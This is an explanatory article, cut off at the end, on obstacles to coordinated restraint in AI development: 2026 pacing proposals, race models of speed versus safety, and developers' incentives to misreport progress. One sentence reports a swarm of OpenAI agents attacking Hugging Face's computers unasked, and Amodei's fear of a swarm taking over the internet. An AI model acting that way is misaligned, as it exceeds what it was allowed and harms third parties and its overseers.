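# Obstacles to coordinated restraint in AI development: misreported progress and defection by single actors

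## Proposals to limit AI development and the parties they would bind

Coordinated restraint in AI development is an agreement among competing companies or states to slow, cap or pause some part of that development. The most important competitors are the frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that build AI systems at or near the most capable level. As of December 2026, no treaty binds them to such a limit. During that year, however, the heads of several leading American laboratories publicly supported a slower pace, and the US and Chinese governments had to respond.

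In these proposals, compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A party defects when it breaks an agreed limit, openly or in secret, or when it refuses to join and carries on developing AI. Verification is the inspection, measurement or monitoring that parties use to check whether others are keeping the agreement.

Two obstacles can defeat an agreement to limit AI development even when every party wants one. Developers have reasons to overstate their progress, understate it or disclose only the part that suits them, so the parties may negotiate a limit without knowing how far each has progressed. A single developer can also break a limit that the others would keep, because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or suspects that another party is already cheating. The two obstacles reinforce each other, since a party that cannot believe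 its rivals' reports has more reason to suspect them of cheating.

### What the limits would cover

A pause stops some part of AI development, usually the training of more capable models, until a stated condition holds. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that developers pause together when a model fails. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

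A cap allows AI development to continue up to a set limit. The limit can apply to compute. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that the next stage of AI progress depends on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would significantly delay it. A cap can also limit what models are able to do. This kind of cap is more closely tied to the danger but harder to enforce, because a developer may learn that a model exceeds the limit only after building and testing it.

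A limit on the rate of progress lets capability keep rising, but more slowly. Supporters call this "pacing", and their main target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. One possible rule would make developers wait between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that his company has begun with a 14-day wait.

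Last, governments could ban particular uses, such as the design of biological weapons, and leave the race for general capability alone.

An inspector would have to check these forms of limit in very different ways. New data centres are large physical objects that an inspector can look for, but checking a rate of progress requires an agreed measure, which does not yet exist. Leicht (2026), who prefers pacing to a pause, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in operation, and that as a result opponents attack plans that supporters do not hold and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

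### Who would have to take part

The list of necessary parties is short. It includes the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI), and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two governments must also take part, both because inspectors would need their permission to cross borders and because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects some useful forms of coordination to need government support because of antitrust law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

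If the leading AI company stopped development alone, its competitors would keep working, and the frontier would advance again once they caught up. The delay would roughly equal the leader's head start over the second-place company, which is small when companies are closely matched. Anthropic concedes that one laboratory could pause at once but argues that this would mostly change which company leads. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the estimate of the delay does not depend on who makes it.

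The same calculation applies to countries. If American developers would reach some level of capability a number of months before Chinese ones, they can delay reaching it by up to that many months and still arrive first. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He also thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On either estimate, any time beyond the lead has to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow Chinese development.

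Such an agreement would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay that this is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and electricity they require have many harmless uses, and any developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead.

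In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. She points out that four of the people supposedly helpless before the arms race are themselves saying that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. This is a fair challenge to the idea that impersonal forces drive the race, at least among American companies. It applies less to the Chinese side, where nobody of comparable standing has made a matching offer.

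### The calls of 2026

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei still held that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In the June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark instead wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. They reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and they described full recursive self-improvement as a possibility that could arrive before most institutions were ready. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* drew attention to the awkwardness of a leading developer calling for a slowdown when no treaty would require others to slow down too.

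*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a short statement by 1,171 employees of the rival companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked only for the means to coordinate later, and did not ask anyone to change speed now. That probably helps explain how so many people from competing firms could sign it.

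By early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said that pacing does not mean halting. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company,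 common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed Dario's essay an hour after it appeared ("Dario is right"), Altman did so at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, followed at seven in the evening. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. The endorsements did not commit the four men to the same speed, or even to the same meaning of "slow".

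For the global step Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives the order:

- The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or allowing users to do so.
- A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
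- Harder still is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" loses a country little strategic advantage and may make development much safer. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because two capped arsenals can both deter, whereas if two developers slow down in proportion, the one behind stays behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) treat this as the central problem. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual one.

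Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This fits his argument, since a longer American lead leaves more room to slow down, but it was a poor way to open a negotiation. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry rejected the call for chip restrictions and dismissed his warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the reply to the commerce ministry instead.

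President Trump received Xi Jinping on a state visit later that month. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. A hotline may help the two governments manage an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he wrote on the social network X that the American industry should not pause alone, but that a truly global and verifiable pause that included China would be worth doing. He put the chances of this at "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try". The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because one of his reasons for finding a pause undesirable was that authoritarian states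 might build advanced AI first, and a pause that verifiably bound China would remove that concern.

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) also reports the outcome that Amodei thinks is more realistic. Democracies would adopt their own controls, including export measures that constrain China, while the Chinese Communist Party would limit AI at home because it saw a threat to its rule. Both sides would restrain AI without an agreement between them.

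Asked about the Anthropic CEO's remarks on 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global governance framework based on broad consensus. In the remarks quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), she neither accepted a pause nor ruled one out. Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge.

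### Objections to restraint itself

Some people would oppose a limit even if every party were certain to keep it. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a slowdown will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Others doubt the danger. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence. If so, limiting them would prevent no catastrophe. The growing role of such systems in AI research is evidence against his view, though it does not establish how capable they can become. Leicht objects to a pause on more practical grounds, because a country might halt and then have to resume from a worse position.

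Other critics question who would be in charge. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, so he does not want the industry to police itself, especially under a plan from the leading company.

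Other critics find the proposals far too weak. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

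In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the sincere disagreement to different expectations of how fast AI will advance and what it will be able to do. Someone who expects slow progress will see drawbacks to a limit but almost no benefit. If that person runs a frontier laboratory, they could in good faith refuse a limit that other laboratories wanted.

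## How a race rewards speed over safety, and what information about rivals changes

A developer can believe that AI is dangerous and still take risks with it. If careful work takes time, and the first to finish gains far more than the second, a close rival is reason enough to cut back on safety. Researchers study this pressure with race models, mathematical models in which competitors choose between speed and safety while trying to finish first. These models also help to show what happens when competitors learn the truth about each other's progress, which matters for any agreement on restraint. In some races they take less risk, and in others they take more.

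### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

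The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which can outweigh any difference in skill when µ is small but seldom does when µ is large.

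The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In an example with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has a capability of 1.0.

If both teams know both numbers, A has to lower its safety level to 0.4 to be sure of winning. At a safety level of 0.7, its score would be only 0.7, and B would beat it by setting its own safety level just under 0.3, because losing is worth nothing to B and a 30 percent chance of success is worth something. At 0.4, A's score is 1.0, which B cannot pass even with no precautions, so A wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

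In general, if A leads by Δ and chooses safety s, B can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If B loses, it gets (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead of 0.4 would let A choose a safety level of 0.8.

If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams, again up to a maximum of 1. In this example, s is half the team's capability. A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5, so A wins by 0.7 to 0.5 with a 30 percent chance of disaster. A takes more care than before because it does not know how close B is.

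Finally, suppose neither team knows even its own capability. The equilibrium safety level is then µ/(en), which here equals 1. Both teams take every precaution, A wins, and the risk is zero.

A wins in all three cases, and the competition changes only how safely it wins. A rule that held both teams to full safety would produce the same winner without the danger, which is the best argument for coordinated restraint in the model. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain from such a rule, since A's expected payoff would rise from 0.8 to 1 and B's from 0.4 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, B would gain nothing. Goldstein and Salib's worry that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second is a more concrete version of this problem.

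### When more knowledge means more risk

Knowledge can also make a race safer. Give B a capability of 0.2 instead of 1.0. If A knows this, it has a lead of 1.2 and can take every precaution. If it does not, it still chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30 percent risk for no reason. What matters overall is how often the teams turn out to be close. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

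| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the increase from 33 to 42 percent in the top row "the curse of too much information". They explain that when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, any close finish is dangerous, even between two very capable teams. As µ grows, close finishes become rarer, but not as quickly as races in which every team is weak.

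In the third row, where there is less enmity and skill matters less, shared knowledge instead lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

The column of zeros has probably received too much weight. It describes teams that do not know their own capabilities. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. But it is a poor description of companies that constantly test their own models, and no agreement could remove what they learn from those tests. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, where openness can either help or hurt.

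Adding competitors usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and a firm's success is more likely to lead to disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

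### When the better team can lose

Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They kept the capabilities, safety levels and enmity, and applied them to two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

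exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably the side with the higher score wins. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A side with a lead of 0.4 wins 60 percent of the time at m = 1, 88 percent at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the older one, in which the side with the higher score always wins.

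Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since a state has little reason to give up safety if doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy or openness is safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, openness is safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

This is because the danger under openness comes from near-ties, where a little luck changes the incentives most. As m falls, cutting some safety no longer secures the win, so both states quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. Their incentives change slowly as m falls, so they keep taking risks in races where well-informed states would have stopped.

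A decisiveness of 6 is a high threshold. At that value, a state that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable rival that kept them all more than 99 times in 100. In this example, then, openness does harm only when cutting corners almost decides the outcome. Even then, the harm may be small. With the same enmity and µ, the formulas for a race in which the higher score always wins give a risk of about 49 percent under either condition.

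Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as evidence that decisiveness changes over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast quite accurately how long the work would take. It increased spending enormously, and it later went ahead with the Trinity test even though some scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity rose along with decisiveness and their effects cannot be separated in this case.

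Emery-Xu and colleagues' other cases fit the model less closely. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close rival to the United States, which had let its own satellite project fall behind but put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. The researchers count it as close behind a capable leader, which is a strange description of its position relative to the superpowers. These examples show how the model might apply but do not test it.

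In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, but several AI developers could each run a dangerous system during the race. An extension that also counts the loser's precautions therefore fits AI better. In this extension, every competitor takes fewer precautions, because they slow only that competitor but make all of them safer. If the states do not know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both states contribute equally to overall safety, the formula gives a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's precautions matter, provided that the level was below its maximum to begin with.

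### What honest reports would do

Honest reporting would therefore not make every race safer. If every frontier developer published a truthful and complete account of its progress, a leader that learned it was far ahead could take more care, and a laggard might give up. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But developers that learned they were nearly tied could become more reckless. If the leading American companies are as closely matched as they appear, full disclosure among them carries more of this risk than disclosure between a leader and a distant follower.

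Whether disclosing capabilities helps depends on how decisive the AI race is, which people disagree about. Openness should help if competitors can copy each other's advances within months, because a small lead is then worth little. The case for it is weaker if AI systems that build their successors turn a small lead into a large one, which would make the race highly decisive. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against giving in to hype about imminent progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Amodei's report of drastically faster progress since the summer of 2026 makes that estimate much harder to rely on. The case for disclosing capabilities may be weakening while demand for an agreement grows.

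Secrecy is also risky because it leaves weak competitors unsure of their position and can lead strong ones to believe they are behind. The United States, for example, built up its missile force in the late 1950s partly because it greatly overestimated the Soviet one.

Competitors in these models also choose a safety level only once, and they cannot make promises, watch for cheating or respond to it, as they could under an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that where agreements are possible, information may let each state make its behaviour depend on the other's, but they leave this for later work. The "curse" concerns only reports of a rival's capability, not reports that the rival is keeping its precautions. It is therefore no argument against inspecting whether a rival is keeping to a limit, though an inspection might also reveal capability.

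More recent work drops some of these simplifications. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, shows that even a truthful warning about a hazard can speed up a competitor, because the competitor infers that the company issuing it has made progress. All of these models treat capability as a single number that a team could announce. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may well disagree about who is ahead.

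### The laggard's gamble

The competitor that is behind has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety. In the two-team example with everything known, the trailing team, B, takes no precautions at all when enmity is 1. When enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, half of A's. If the higher score always wins, B's recklessness does harm only by forcing A to take risks. If luck plays a part, B sometimes wins, and the world's safety then depends on the precautions of the less careful team.

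*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. The danger comes from a laggard that is close behind a bitter rival. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

This gives a leader something to bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize for technological leadership is high, however, this works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

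*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which simulated players copy whichever strategies do well. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In a short race, where the final prize far outweighs the gains along the way, everyone would do better if all played safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe play spreads through the population only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe players move one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, nearly all players end up unsafe, although all would be better off safe.

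Han and colleagues conclude that, below the lower threshold, regulation could reduce welfare by discouraging worthwhile risks. But they define welfare as the competitors' average payoff, so that conclusion does not apply to risks to everyone else.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people play a game of this kind. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

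Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved a player forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved a player forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 or 2 units depending on the rival's choice, compared with 1 or 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

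Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the group with a 10 percent risk, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Participants still chose Unsafe in 64, 56 and 56 percent of decisions respectively, from the second round on.

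Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Its mix of people was also different, with 69 percent South African compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits and account for the pairing of players.

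The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, controlling for race position and the participant's own last move. The analysis was exploratory, but the association is strong and agrees with many earlier experiments in which people reciprocated both cooperation and betrayal.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without the control for a player's first-round choice, the p-value rises to 0.11. After rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, also associates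 being behind with unsafe play and again finds that the rival's previous move matters most.

The rules may also explain any effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round at no risk. That choice makes sense even without any fear of falling behind. A developer trailing in a real race would not be protected if its AI system caused a catastrophe.

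The experiment shows that ordinary people will take risks that are bad for both sides when the rules reward speed, even without an unusual taste for risk. It cannot show how much of this the competition caused, because every participant had a rival. The setting was also very different from a decision by a company's board or a government. The players had about 20 minutes and a few pounds at stake, they could not negotiate, and their setbacks hurt nobody else.

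The players may matter as much as the payoffs. Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The models are poor stand-ins for human decision-makers, and a smaller model that the researchers tested on the rules often failed to track the state of the race. Still, the models behaved very differently under the same incentives, which gives some support to Grace's doubt that the race leaves its participants no choice.

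The experiment also does not settle the disagreement about openness, because participants could always see both players' progress, past choices and accumulated risk. Hiding the rival's progress from half of the pairs would directly test the effect of openness.

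## Why developers overstate or understate their progress

AI developers learn much of what they know about their competitors from what those competitors choose to publish. A frontier developer publishes for several audiences at once. Investors like to hear that a breakthrough is close, but a regulator may respond to the same announcement with new restrictions. A company can misreport its progress to suit one of these audiences without saying anything false.

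### What each audience rewards

Funders reward overstatement. A developer that wants money for data centres has to persuade investors that it will finish at or near the front.

Recruiting and sales also give developers a reason to overstate their progress. Researchers want to work where the best models are, and a business choosing a supplier for several years cares about next year's model as well as today's. Outsiders can test a model only after its release, yet rivals negotiating a limit most need to know about unreleased models.

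In science, credit goes to whoever announces first. A researcher who waits to rerun an experiment or tidy up a proof may lose it.

Companies that are behind may publish more than those that are ahead, so a burst of papers can be a sign of weakness. In *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025) examined a 2011 American law that began awarding patents to the first inventor to file, which put slow filers at a disadvantage. Firms that lagged in a technology then published more science about it. A likely reason is that published work can stop a rival from patenting the same idea.

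Developers have a reason to understate their progress when a regulation applies only above some level of capability. They can avoid the regulation by reporting a result below that level or by not running the test. Under the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, a developer whose model failed a test would have to stop work, and so would its competitors, which gives every participant a reason to test less rigorously.

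Trade secrecy has a similar effect. Even news of a success can help a rival, because it shows that the problem is solvable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's early success always benefits its opponent for this reason. The drug industry provides good evidence that competition makes firms disclose less. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13 percent less likely to report its own clinical trial results. Nobody has comparable data for AI, where outsiders do not know which experiments took place.

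Very large rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing their intermediate breakthroughs, according to a model in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025). If developers believe that the first very powerful AI will be worth more than everything that follows, they will probably be unusually secretive about the steps towards it.

Firms also hide their failures. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, mentions a model in which a firm abandons a dead end and says nothing, so that its rival keeps spending money on it.

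States that want to deter an enemy can gain from overstating or understating their strength. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American military secrecy, warns that an adversary that knows nothing of secret weapons may become too confident of victory and start a war. But revealing a weapon can provoke the adversary into spending heavily on countermeasures, which secrecy would delay. A government that hoped to discourage a rival from racing could exaggerate its lead in AI, much as Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force. If it feared sabotage or an embargo on chips, it would do better to hide the lead. Exaggeration can also backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

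These pressures do not cancel out, and an outsider cannot correct for them by adjusting every claim by the same amount. A company can talk up its next model to investors and play down the model's dangers to a legislature in the same month.

### Misleading without lying

Suppose two developers have equally good models, whose scores on a test vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. One developer publishes the average of five runs and the other publishes the best of five. The second will typically appear about 2.3 points ahead, although both have reported true scores. Investors and recruits who compare the two numbers will prefer the second developer.

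Once readers learn that most published scores are best scores, they discount every score, including the modest developer's honest average. That developer can explain its method in a footnote, but it will probably find it easier to publish its best run as well. Both scores are then inflated by the same amount, though neither company set out to deceive anyone. Neither has gained anything, and if only one returns to reporting averages, it will appear to have fallen behind.

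A norm of this kind also affects who writes the announcements. A researcher who describes a result as promising competes for grants and jobs with one who describes a similar result as a breakthrough. If funders and employers cannot easily tell the results apart, the second researcher will tend to win, and over time fewer modest people will hold senior positions.

Leaving out results misleads as much as exaggerating them. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite a finding that studies with null results are 40 percent less likely to be published than those with statistically significant results, and 60 percent less likely to be written up in any form. A field can therefore look more successful than it is even if every paper in it is accurate.

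Norms can also make developers understate their progress. If most companies publish only the safety tests that the law requires, a company that volunteers an alarming result will look like the most dangerous one, though it may only have searched harder. Its competitors will then have a reason to withhold their own alarming results. A ban on false statements would do little to make reports comparable, because companies could still omit results without lying. The parties to a limit on AI development would need to agree in advance which tests to run, how many times to run them, and which results they must share.

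### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

The standard account of how misreporting prevents agreement comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that because war destroys lives and resources, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

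In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so any division that gives each side at least $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both sides $80. At least one of them is wrong, and they fail to reach a settlement that both would accept if they knew the truth.

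The same arithmetic applies to an AI race. Suppose the prize for finishing first is worth 100, and the danger and waste of racing reduce each developer's payoff by 20. If two developers each feel sure of winning, they will find no limit that satisfies both, even though a limit would benefit both.

Fearon attributes the failure to ignorance combined with each side's desire for a good deal, which discourages the two from sharing what they know. Each side may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep an enemy from preparing. In talks on capping data centres, a country whose developers are behind could claim they have nearly caught up and demand an equal share. A country whose developers are ahead might conceal their lead so that the others would accept equal terms, which would preserve that lead.

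Talking does not solve this problem when lying carries no penalty. In Fearon's model, state A seizes as much of a disputed territory as it likes, and state B then accepts the loss or fights. A does not know how willing B is to fight, but B can make an announcement before A acts. If some announcement would persuade A to take less, B would make it whether or not it was true. A knows this, so it ignores whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

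A state's announcement is more believable when it is backed by a step that a weaker state would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputations at home. But such steps can bring war closer. Similarly, an AI developer can give convincing evidence of its strength by releasing a powerful model or building an enormous data centre, but doing so speeds up the race that the parties are trying to slow.

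Fearon's best historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and the Russians might have been more willing to if they had known this. But they had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained how it planned to.

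A laboratory with a secret method is in much the same position. Its rivals may think it is bluffing if it claims an advance without proof, but proving the claim by explaining the method would let them copy it.

The comparison with war has limits. Fearon acknowledges that states may build reputations for honesty if they deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances. AI companies release models much more often than states fight wars, so outsiders catch some exaggerations within months. Frequent releases help less with unreleased systems, which a limit would mainly concern. Even with honest information, a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a deal, which is Fearon's second obstacle. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both obstacles to AI and describes the second as more dangerous.

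### Why silence should give a developer away

The states in Fearon's model cannot prove what they say. Economists have studied cases where proof is possible, and their basic result is that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will do so voluntarily.

Suppose ten companies have made progress worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each can prove its figure at no cost, and investors value a silent company at the average of all the silent ones. If every company keeps quiet, investors value each at 5.5, so those worth 6 or more gain by revealing their figures. The remaining five are worth 3 on average, so those worth 4 and 5 gain by revealing theirs too. The company worth 3 then does the same, followed by the company worth 2. The company worth 1 has nothing to gain by revealing its figure, but investors can infer it because no other company is still silent.

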